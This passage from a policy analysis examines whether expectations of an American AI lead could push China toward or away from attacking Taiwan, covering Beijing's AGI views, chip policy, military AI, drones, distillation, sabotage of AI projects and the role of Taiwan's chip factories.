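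At least one supporter of AGI, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session, though the leaders did not necessarily believe what they heard. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world, not just process data. Other senior figures play down AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, considers it more important to bring AI to everyone, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, contrasts China's practical aims with an American interest in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

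Chinese companies' practice is closer to American practice than their theories suggest. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American term. Qian therefore warns against judging China's ambitions by how often its documents mention AGI. Her warning also applies to the argument about war. Xi could have a strong AGI effort that nobody in Beijing calls by that name, which would make an American lead look less permanent.

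### Is Beijing acting as if time were short?

Beijing's treatment of American chips is the best public evidence that Chinese leaders do not expect a decisive breakthrough soon. If Xi expected the AI race to end in 2027, he would not be keeping the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of Chinese data centers. Schneider thinks Beijing's long timelines for AI explain the policy, since Chinese companies can put up with worse chips for several years if the aim is to stop depending on foreign ones.

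The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also saw few Chinese orders for the H200 and thought that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". If he is right, Beijing is accepting a long delay by not buying American ones. It may fear hidden controls in American hardware or distrust a supply that Washington can cut off, but neither would be a good reason to turn down compute if the AI race would be settled within a year.

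Chinese developers also seem to have adjusted to the chip shortage. Researchers who attended the Shanghai conference described it in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Developers still want more advanced chips, and their engineers spend a lot of time making models run on Chinese chips. But their adjustment to the shortage suggests that they don't expect the next year to decide everything.

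AEI, a Washington think tank, describes a panel discussion at which a participant named Krejsa said that if he were Xi, and had heard what American AI companies were predicting, he would find even a slight American lead "nearly intolerable". This assumes Xi takes those predictions seriously, and it isn't clear that he does. The panel largely left Krejsa's question unanswered, but AEI itself concluded that Chinese policymakers care far more about getting AI into use.

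Chinese leaders' expectations could change quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model good enough to alarm American policymakers. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consulting firm, argued that Chinese officials saw the dangers of large models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but took safety more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Schneider thought the "normal technology" view could be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and he did not doubt that Beijing would change course if it encountered something much scarier.

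But Chinese leaders could be alarmed about AI without fearing an American lead. If a Chinese model caused the alarm, Xi would see that China was close to the frontier. An American model that no Chinese company could match would be more dangerous, particularly if Chinese developers could not copy it by training on its outputs. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that judgment is still reasonable.

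### How Chinese media received *AI 2027*

Chinese coverage of the scenario *AI 2027* is a rough test of how freely Chinese media can discuss such a race. In the scenario, China steals an American model and is later betrayed by its own AI. Chinese writers began covering it within a day of its publication in April 2025, but many left out these events. One article, which ran on the large news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, went through the scenario's milestones month by month without mentioning China. A user of the video site Bilibili posted the first four parts of a long interview with two of the scenario's authors, but not the later parts, which included a discussion of the race with China.

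People were blunter on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario had about 155,000 views. Some took the forecast seriously because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made good predictions before. Others dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" meant to influence American policy, and many objected to China being cast as the villain. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". So at least some Chinese readers connected the scenario with Taiwan, but anonymous comments aren't evidence of what Xi thinks.

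The scenario's website stayed open to readers in China. If the leadership had considered superintelligence a matter of national survival, it might have censored the scenario more strictly. But most of the coverage had a tiny audience, and censors worry mainly about material that could lead to protests. People who covered the scenario probably removed the passages about China themselves to avoid trouble. All of this happened in the first days after publication, so it can't show whether officials took the idea more seriously a year later.

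### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls war shaped by AI "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese military writers distinguish intelligentization from two older kinds of modernization. Mechanization gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them with sensors, computers and networks. Intelligentization adds AI that combines the sensor data, suggests decisions to commanders and controls groups of drones, so that the PLA can act faster than its enemy. In a 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon.

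When the Party leadership set the PLA's 2027 goal in October 2020, it also told the PLA to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (the military use of AI) and to pursue them together. AI has therefore been part of the modernization program from the start. The program covers military uses of AI such as targeting, command and unmanned weapons. The PLA could make good progress on all of these without AGI, and its drones could remain just as useful even if an American company built AGI.

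The PLA's own AI could give China a reason to wait. For years the PLA has used the slogan "five incapables" to criticize many of its officers for failings such as an inability to judge a situation or make decisions. An army with that problem and no recent experience of war has a lot to gain from software that helps its commanders, but it may need years to get the software working. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defense experts saw serious technical obstacles, including problems with data, networks and testing. An officer who agreed with them would probably want more time.

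But more time would help the PLA only if its AI improved faster than American military AI. A commander who expected American forces to gain more from each year of progress would want to fight before they did. Intelligentization also has no obvious end point. The PLA's modernization targets continue to 2035 and the middle of the century, so a general who insisted on completing it first would postpone a war for decades. The PLA might more plausibly wait for one particular system, such as software that coordinates drones during a landing.

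Journal articles are useful for learning what the PLA thinks it lacks, but much less so for learning when it would fight. Military academics write many of them, often while studying American ideas, and these academics don't decide when China goes to war. An author who describes a problem may also simply want money to solve it.

### What Trump and Xi said about AI

Xi discussed AI with Trump twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on September 24, he told Trump that both countries had strong AI capabilities and should learn from each other, "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He added that humans must keep AI under control. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According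 to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the agreement does not mean that either man expects AI far beyond human ability.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and again said that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

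The next day Bessent said, more specifically, that the leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

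Even a firm agreement would do little to ease the fear that could motivate a preventive war. An American president could personally approve every strike and still have AI that overpowered China. If Xi were mainly worried about an American lead, he would gain more from limits on the capabilities of American models or from inspections of the largest data centers. The Chinese accounts of the two meetings record no such request. He has instead complained about American restrictions. In July he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told the Asia Society researchers that export controls and blacklists were now their main grievance. Some of that anger may come from a fear of being left behind for good, but wanting to buy chips and sell products would explain it just as well.

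Taiwan came up at both meetings, separately from AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Xi treats AI as an area for cooperation and Taiwan as a dispute in both Xinhua's English report of that meeting and the longer Chinese-language one, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026).

### Signs that AI had entered Beijing's thinking on Taiwan

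The clearest sign would be a statement from Xi or the Central Military Commission, or in an authoritative PLA textbook, that American progress in AI had changed when China should act against Taiwan. Beijing might never publish one. Xi's order about 2027 became known through American intelligence, and a link between AI and Taiwan could emerge the same way. China could also reveal the link in bargaining, by offering restraint over Taiwan in return for limits on American AI, or by threatening the island if American companies went ahead with a particular model.

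A change in behavior would be easier to see but harder to interpret. Beijing might take over a leading AI company and keep its best model for the state, which Schneider and two of his colleagues each gave a 15% chance. It might suddenly stockpile foreign chips and memory, or move data centers to protected sites. It could do any of these things because of cyberattacks or export controls rather than Taiwan. They would be much more worrying if the PLA were also calling up reservists and gathering ships. If Beijing were waiting because of AI, it might delay a major exercise or deployment until some AI system was ready, and PLA writers might argue in articles that a landing should not go ahead without it.

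The official accounts of the two summits contain none of this, and neither do the public American assessments of what would drive a Chinese attack. Diplomatic accounts are unlikely to include it, though, and PLA writing, which is more likely to, is largely closed to outsiders. For now, the easiest indicator to watch is the H200 chips in Hong Kong. If Beijing suddenly let in all 600,000 after turning them away for months, it would suggest that someone in the top leadership had become less sure that China could wait for its own chips.

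## Could an expected American lead deter or delay an attack?

An American lead in AI could also make an attack on Taiwan less likely. American and Taiwanese forces might use AI to defeat a landing. China might expect to catch up, or find safer ways than war to slow American developers. Chinese leaders might hesitate because they cannot tell how close a breakthrough is or how much it would matter.

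AI weapons can stop a landing only once soldiers have them. If Beijing expects them, it has a reason to attack before then, so a program to build them could either prevent a war or hasten one.

### How AI might help to stop a landing

American strategy for Taiwan relies on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment. In written testimony to the Senate in 2026, Paparo said he wanted a military posture in the western Pacific that "renders aggression infeasible". A defender can accept losing hundreds of cheap drones to stop a few crowded troop ships.

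Paparo said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an unmanned "hellscape". Warrior Maven noted that China can jam the signals that control unmanned weapons. AI guidance is one way to counter jamming, because it lets a drone that loses its radio link keep flying toward a target its pilot has already picked, and navigate by camera if it loses GPS.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need to launch about 125 to 143 drones to get 100 to their targets, instead of 500 to 1,000.

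That estimate comes from research on the war in Ukraine, which is mostly a land war. Warships carry their own radar and missiles, and the open sea has few landmarks for a camera to steer by. Steckler also notes that the strikes are still imprecise and that every unmanned system needs at least one human pilot. The best object-recognition software performs about 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry than in the laboratory.

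AI has made a bigger difference to how fast American forces can pick targets. Before the Pentagon adopted its Maven system, analysts processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000, according to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day, so they could evidently process targets much faster than they could strike them.

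The same would probably be true in a war over Taiwan, where finding ships faster would help only if US forces had enough weapons to fire at them. In April, Paparo told Congress that weapons production was "misaligned" with the threats and that he was short of destroyers and attack submarines (The Washington Times, 2026).

### What the United States had fielded by late 2026

The Pentagon has promised more drones for the Pacific than it is known to have delivered. Through its Replicator program, it aimed to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years, particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The total is secret, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that the program seemed to have fielded only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Supporters say its greater benefit was changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. In December 2025, Paparo said Replicator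 was "very much alive" under a new office.

A larger program, Drone Dominance, aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 after a first round of tests and planned to buy about 60,000 after a second (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). More than half of the total therefore depends on later rounds, the last of which is not due until the second half of 2027.

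These drones are also short-range weapons. Only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometers in the first round, but in the second, all 11 models tested over long distances reached 15 kilometers. Both distances are far less than the width of the Taiwan Strait, so drones like these could attack troops and landing craft near the beaches only if they were already on the island when the war began.

The Pentagon has put the Middle East ahead of the Pacific in supplying drones and drone defenses. In 2026 it sent more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to the command fighting Iran, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). More than 24,000 were defenses against enemy drones. The rest included about 1,300 attack drones and 100 unmanned boats and underwater vehicles. The Pentagon said it would rapidly expand deliveries to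 the Pacific but gave no number.

The Navy is also at an early stage. In October it deployed an unmanned vessel to support an aircraft carrier group for the first time (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*).

Steckler doubts that the American military can change quickly in peacetime. He notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test and expects changing how it fights to be harder. A war with China would remove many of the obstacles, but possibly too late to matter. American companies could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese components, and none exist yet.

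### Taiwan's slow adoption of military AI

Taiwan also plans to overwhelm an invasion force with cheap, mass-produced drones, according to CNAS's *Inside Taiwan’s Plan to Deter a Chinese Invasion* (2026). Its army already has about 2,000 American Altius-600 attack drones, which hit targets at sea for the first time in June 2026, according to Lariosa's *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (2026). The Altius can fly about 160 kilometers, far enough to cross the strait at its narrowest. Its nine-pound warhead is a threat to landing craft but is unlikely to sink a large ship. Taiwan is also developing swarms of drones that coordinate with one another. It has finished flight simulations and is working toward trials over the sea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms*.

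Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its military has barely begun to use AI. For *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, Chao and Bresnick (2026) reviewed everything Taiwan's military journals and its defense ministry's think tank had published on AI since 2023. They found nearly 50 articles, compared with nearly 90 on unmanned systems. Only about a third of the AI articles discussed Taiwan's own problems.

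Those articles identified six barriers. The defense ministry has set no common standards, so the army, navy and air force may buy systems that cannot work together. It lacks cloud storage and computing capacity, and its data is scattered and uneven in quality. To keep out Chinese spies, the military cuts its networks off from the internet, which makes AI software hard to update. Fear of espionage also weakens its ties with private companies. The military has too few people with AI skills, and it has filled only about 80% of its positions overall.

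Taiwan's defense ministry has set up an AI office, but politics has slowed progress. A special defense budget in May 2026 paid for American weapons and cut programs for Taiwan's own emerging technology.

Taiwan's drones can still be useful despite these barriers. Soldiers can fly an Altius without a cloud network, and in a war they might have to, since China would probably try to cut the island's communications. The barriers matter more for more ambitious projects, such as combining data from American and Taiwanese sensors to track a whole invasion fleet.

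### Would AI favor the defender?

Even if the United States kept its lead in AI, it might not gain an equally large advantage on the battlefield. A RAND team (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI could affect four competitions in warfare: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense.

They expect AI to favor quantity, because autonomous aircraft need no pilots and can be much cheaper. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates this with an example in which 950 simpler drones defeat 300 advanced fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

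The result comes from the Lanchester square law, a model of battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. It measures a force's strength as

quality × number².

The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, compared with 1 × 950², or 902,500, for the drones. If they fought until all the fighters were gone, about 304 drones would be left, which is the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

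So a side with three times the numbers can cancel out its opponent's ninefold advantage in quality. The RAND team estimated that a robotic fighter would cost about a fifth as much as China's crewed J-20, so three would cost less than two-thirds as much as one J-20.

Cheap weapons could help Taiwan, since a fleet of expensive ships is a good target for them. But China could also build cheap weapons, and American drone makers still depend on Chinese parts. Lanchester's square law applies only to forces that can reach the battle, so 100,000 drones in American warehouses would add nothing to Taiwan's strength on the first day.

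The RAND team expects AI to help forces hide as well as find each other. Software could direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move units when no satellite is overhead. Extra computing power would not necessarily expose the deception, because combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Taiwan would probably gain more from this than the PLA, because its missile launchers can hide in cities and mountains, while an invasion fleet has to cross open water. However, the PLA could also send decoy ships.

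The team expects a mixed command system to survive, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units would still know different things even with AI. The PLA may find this hard if it is right in its criticism that many of its own officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions.

Cyber attackers now have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. But if hackers took over an AI system that guarded a network, they could gain access to the whole network. Both possibilities matter a lot to Taiwan, because its power and communications would be early targets in a war.

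### Why a promised weapon can invite an early attack

Suppose Xi thought a landing had a 40% chance of success today and expected new American drones to reduce that to 25% within a year. The drones would not protect Taiwan until they arrived. If he had already decided to take the island and was unsure only about when, the announcement of the drones would be a reason to attack before then. This is the preventive-war logic described earlier, with a weapons program causing the expected decline in his odds.

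Japan faced a similar choice before it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In July 1940, Congress had approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy, but the new ships would take years to build. Japanese naval planners calculated that their fleet would be strongest relative to the American one in late 1941 and would then fall far behind. The American oil embargo was a more immediate reason for the attack, but the coming American ships made waiting look worse.

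*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command should reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo of November 30, 2026. The command is intended to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. The date alone is a poor reason for China to hurry, because it is a target for setting up a headquarters, which needs authorization from Congress, and meeting it may not immediately improve Taiwan's defenses.

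The promise of American drones would also affect Beijing's timing only if Beijing believed it. In 2024, Zhang Hua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that the United States could build the promised number, and Replicator's shortfall a year later gave his view some support. Chinese planners who share his doubts are not deterred by the promised drones, and have no reason to rush an attack before they arrive. The danger of an early attack is greatest when a program is large, credible and still a year or two from delivery.

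Washington can reduce the danger by delivering weapons before it publicizes them and by relying in the meantime on those it already has. Altman reported that Paparo says he has most of his anti-ship weapons but needs others, including Patriot interceptors and long-range strike missiles. Drones are also less effective against a blockade, which the PLA could enforce with ships and aircraft well away from the coast.

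### If China expects to catch up

A Chinese leader who expects to catch up in AI has less reason to think his chance to take Taiwan is running out. China could copy or steal American models, and it could buy more chips or make its own. As described above, Beijing has been turning away American chips to help its own industry, which suggests that it thinks it has time to catch up.

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train one model on a stronger model's outputs. They send the stronger model difficult questions and train their own model on its best answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

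That example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, and that Beijing encouraged it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

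A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement matters for Taiwan because, if the official is right, American measures against distillation could widen the gap and give Beijing more reason to fear being left behind. Chinese developers could keep up reasonably well without distillation if the other two are right.

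The gap may already be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation.

The faster AI is improving, the larger a nine-month gap becomes. If time horizons double every four months, a model nine months behind can manage tasks about a fifth as long as the leading model can. If AI research sped up so much that horizons doubled every two months, it could manage tasks only about one twenty-third as long. A Chinese leader who is comfortable being a few months behind today might not be if an intelligence explosion began.

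Distillation also cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it works only if developers can get the model's answers. If an American company built a superhuman AI researcher and used it only internally, Chinese developers would have none of its answers to train on when they needed distillation most. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

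Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would give China the model itself. Delaney argues that if China could keep doing this well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to attack. The main objection, he notes, is that China might not have enough compute to compete even with the same models. With about seven times as much compute, American developers could run about seven times as many copies.

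### Sabotage instead of invasion

Beijing could also try to slow American AI directly, by hacking a training run or damaging a data center. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, forecast that great powers would do this to stop a rival from gaining superintelligence alone. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each country would hold back from racing because it expected the others to sabotage its project.

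The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Nuclear retaliation comes after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a country has to act before its rival's project succeeds, while it is still unclear how dangerous the project is.

As discussed earlier, Delaney gives Chinese action against American AI a 42% chance, but MAIM also requires Washington to back down instead of risking a world war. He gives that a 60% chance, which lowers the probability that MAIM works as described to about 25%.

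Sabotage could make an invasion of Taiwan less attractive even if Washington did not back down. If cyberattacks could prevent half of the expected fall in China's chance of winning, with little loss to China, then in the preventive-war example China would have to think the forecast breakthrough twice as likely before an attack made sense. Sabotage also takes effect sooner than cutting off Taiwan's chips, which would take months to do serious damage. An attack on a training run could interrupt it the same day.

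Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examined MAIM for RAND soon after MAIM was published. Mazarr's later doubts about thresholds and intelligence, described earlier, apply to sabotage as well as to war, though a government can launch a cyberattack on weaker evidence than it would need to go to war. Delaney adds that the United States could increase its compute in small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke an attack. But China could start with minor sabotage to show Washington which steps it would not tolerate.

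China would also have to repeat the sabotage after each delay, and Washington would be better prepared each time. The United States might retaliate with its own cyberattacks on China, and either side might mistake an attack on a civilian data center for the start of a larger war. If this happened during a crisis over Taiwan, sabotage might start a war over the island, even though China had chosen it as an alternative to war.

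Protecting American AI also conflicts with leaving China an alternative to war. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might advise American companies to build data centers in remote places and use less than the best cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing and interfere without killing many people. Washington probably wouldn't agree to that, and spies and criminals could use the same weaknesses. But if American data centers became too secure to sabotage, Taiwan's chip factories would still be within range of Chinese missiles. A leader determined to slow American AI would then have a slightly stronger reason to attack Taiwan.

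### Does uncertainty encourage waiting?

Neither Chinese leaders nor the Pentagon knows when an AI breakthrough will come or what it would do for the American military. Steckler points out that faster targeting greatly increased the scale of American strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success, so a Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that no war has yet been won because of AI.

In the simple preventive-war model, uncertainty has no effect of its own because only the expected loss matters. A 50% chance that Beijing's odds of winning will fall by 0.2 is equivalent to a 25% chance that they will fall by 0.4. But the model leaves out what a leader could learn by waiting. He can usually delay an invasion but cannot undo one, so if the next year of AI progress would show whether the breakthrough was real, waiting could let him avoid a disastrous war over a threat that never appeared.

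Waiting to learn more makes sense for China only if the evidence arrives before the damage. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to last months or years, long enough for China to notice and respond, but he admits that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch Beijing unprepared. He also notes that Chinese spies could follow American progress accurately and still misjudge its consequences. China has recently had fairly good chances to learn because American companies sell many of their models and publish test results. If they kept their best systems secret, Beijing would have less reason to expect another year of waiting to settle the question.

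The main argument against relying on uncertainty is that armed forces plan for the worst. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told American forces that they "have to assume" autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). A Chinese general could say the same about American drones, or assume that the United States has a secret AI system far better than anything it has released. If nobody in Beijing could disprove that, the fear could grow on very little evidence.

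But governments preparing for the worst usually buy weapons and disperse their forces, and starting a war is a much bigger step. A planner who assumed the worst about American AI would also have to assume the worst about an invasion: that the drones already on Taiwan would work, that the United States would fight, and that the war might turn nuclear. Pessimism would make him attack only if he were much more pessimistic about peace than about war. A leader might think that way if his officers were afraid to give him bad news about the PLA but felt free to exaggerate the American threat.

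## Does Washington gain or lose by waiting?

Washington's declared policy on Taiwan is to oppose any unilateral change to the status quo, so every year without an attack is a success. A Chinese leader who thinks time is against him can invade. An American president has no similar use for a war, because the island is already friendly, but he could act early by promising outright to defend Taiwan, stationing troops there or stopping all chip sales to China. Waiting means putting off such steps to avoid a crisis while the American position improves.

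### The case for playing for time

The National Security Strategy of November 2025 comes closest to an official argument for waiting (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In it, the Trump administration wrote that keeping America's economic and technological lead was the surest long-term way to prevent a large war. It also listed AI among the technologies that would decide the future of military power. If the administration is right and the American lead in AI is growing, Washington should want several quiet years in the Taiwan Strait. It could use them to turn better models into better weapons and cyber defenses, then negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position.

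The administration also wanted to deter a war over Taiwan by "preserving military overmatch", meaning clearly superior forces, so it was not relying on AI alone. It gave no date for any AI milestone.

Peace also protects the American supply of Taiwanese chips. Sherry Hsiao argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* in September 2026 that the AI race had made Taiwan more important to Washington but had changed much less for Beijing, which wanted the island long before large language models existed. Nvidia's newest AI system depends on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, were considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad. Treasury Secretary Bessent said at Davos in January 2026 that Taiwan made 97% of high-end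 chips and called the possible loss of its factories an "economic apocalypse", Hürriyet Daily News reported.

The AI forecasts strengthen this argument. In the earlier example, a year without Taiwan's chips left American developers with 46% of their planned compute. If a breakthrough is one or two years away and American companies are likely to reach it first, they have more to lose from a war in 2027 than from one in most other years.

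Trump has acted as if he wants to wait, though apparently not because of AI. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) reports that around his meeting with Xi in May 2026, while he was holding back arms for Taiwan, he said the United States did not need a war "9,500 miles away". Nobody has published evidence that he is waiting for an AI breakthrough.

He may not have a settled plan. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), Jacques deLisle called American commitments to Taiwan after the May summit an "unstrategic ambiguity" and cautioned against reading major change into passing events. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) noted that the National Defense Strategy, published two months after the National Security Strategy, did not mention Taiwan.

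Waiting helps Washington only if it uses the time. If it delays Taiwan's weapons to keep relations with Beijing calm, it loses some of the benefit of waiting.

### The case that time favors China

The opposite view is that China is catching up, so Washington will have fewer options later. Hsiao wrote that Chinese companies appeared to have narrowed the gap since May 2026, and that most people measure the American lead in months. She also doubted that TSMC's American factories would make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reached a decisive stage. By late November, there were signs that the gap might be widening again. Nobody can confidently say whether the lead will last long enough to matter in the Taiwan Strait.

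The PLA keeps adding ships and missiles whether or not Chinese AI keeps up. Suppose its growth lowers America's chance of successfully defending Taiwan by 4 percentage points a year. Suppose too that AI raises that chance by 10 points a year, but only from the fourth year, because the US military needs three years to turn new models into working weapons. America's chance would fall by 12 points over the first three years, then rise by 6 points a year, returning to its starting level by the end of the fifth year.

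In this example, waiting eventually benefits Washington, but only after its position worsens dangerously for three years. If Beijing could foresee this, its best time to act would be at the three-year mark, just before American AI began to make a difference. If the United States lost its AI lead during those three years, its position might never recover.

Americans who believed they were running out of time might want drastic action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended an American response to news that China was close to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This was an exercise, and an aggressive response need not mean war. But these participants took the view that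 analysts worry Beijing might take, that a state about to fall behind should act before that happens.

Even so, this gives Washington little reason to seek a confrontation over Taiwan. Attacking Chinese forces in the strait would not slow Chinese AI much, and it would endanger the factories that American AI depends on. If American officials thought the military balance was getting worse, the sensible way to act early would be to arm Taiwan faster, which they have good reason to do anyway.

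### Would Americans still fight for Taiwan if its chips came from Arizona?

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied Taiwan's defense to chip production. He wanted American factories to make half the chips the United States uses, and told Taiwan that this was "vital for you", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). Lutnick warned that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defense unless Taiwan moved a significant share of production, Lawrence Chung of the South China Morning Post reported.

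Lutnick reversed the silicon shield argument. "If you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" he asked, in a CNN report carried by KEYT. He meant that a war would cut off the chips the United States needed to fight it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had likewise urged governments to secure domestic supplies of AI chips and drones instead of relying on Taiwan.

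A member of Taiwan's negotiating team said it had never agreed to a 50-50 split. Taiwanese companies still committed to invest at least $250 billion in American chipmaking in a trade deal of January 15, 2026, according to Domino Theory's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. On December 4, while Trump was visiting the Arizona site, TSMC's chief executive promised another $100 billion, which could bring the total in Arizona to $365 billion (Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the time he leaves office in January 2029. Hsiao thinks shortages of labor and water may slow construction.

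Many people in Taiwan fear that Washington will care less about the island once the factories have moved. By contrast, Lyle Goldstein, an American critic of intervention, fears that TSMC's investment could pull the United States into a war. His *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) compares the investment to "a large bribe" and argues that protecting factories in Taiwan is no reason to fight a nuclear power. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* predicts that American and Taiwanese chipmaking will become more closely tied, which would give Washington a strong interest in the island's security. *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), a Wall Street Journal opinion article that appeared just before Trump's May summit, argues that the United States should hold firm because it cannot win the AI race if it lets its main rival control the industry on which the race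 depends.

In the National Security Strategy, the administration wrote that Taiwan matters "partly" because of chips but "mostly" because of its location, which opens the way to the wider Pacific and divides Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia. If officials meant what they wrote, TSMC's new factories in Arizona will weaken only the lesser of Washington's two reasons for caring about Taiwan.

Chips also give Washington a stronger reason to prevent a war than to fight one. An invasion would probably leave the factories unable to work, whoever won, but a blockade might leave them undamaged, and breaking it would then restore the supply. Suppose Washington valued its other interests in Taiwan at 100, and working chip factories there at 80 today but only 20 once factories in Arizona could replace them. Suppose also that a successful defense would save the factories 20% of the time against an invasion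 and 80% of the time against a blockade.

| Chinese attack | Value of a successful defense now | Value once Arizona can replace Taiwan | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 116 | 104 | 10% |
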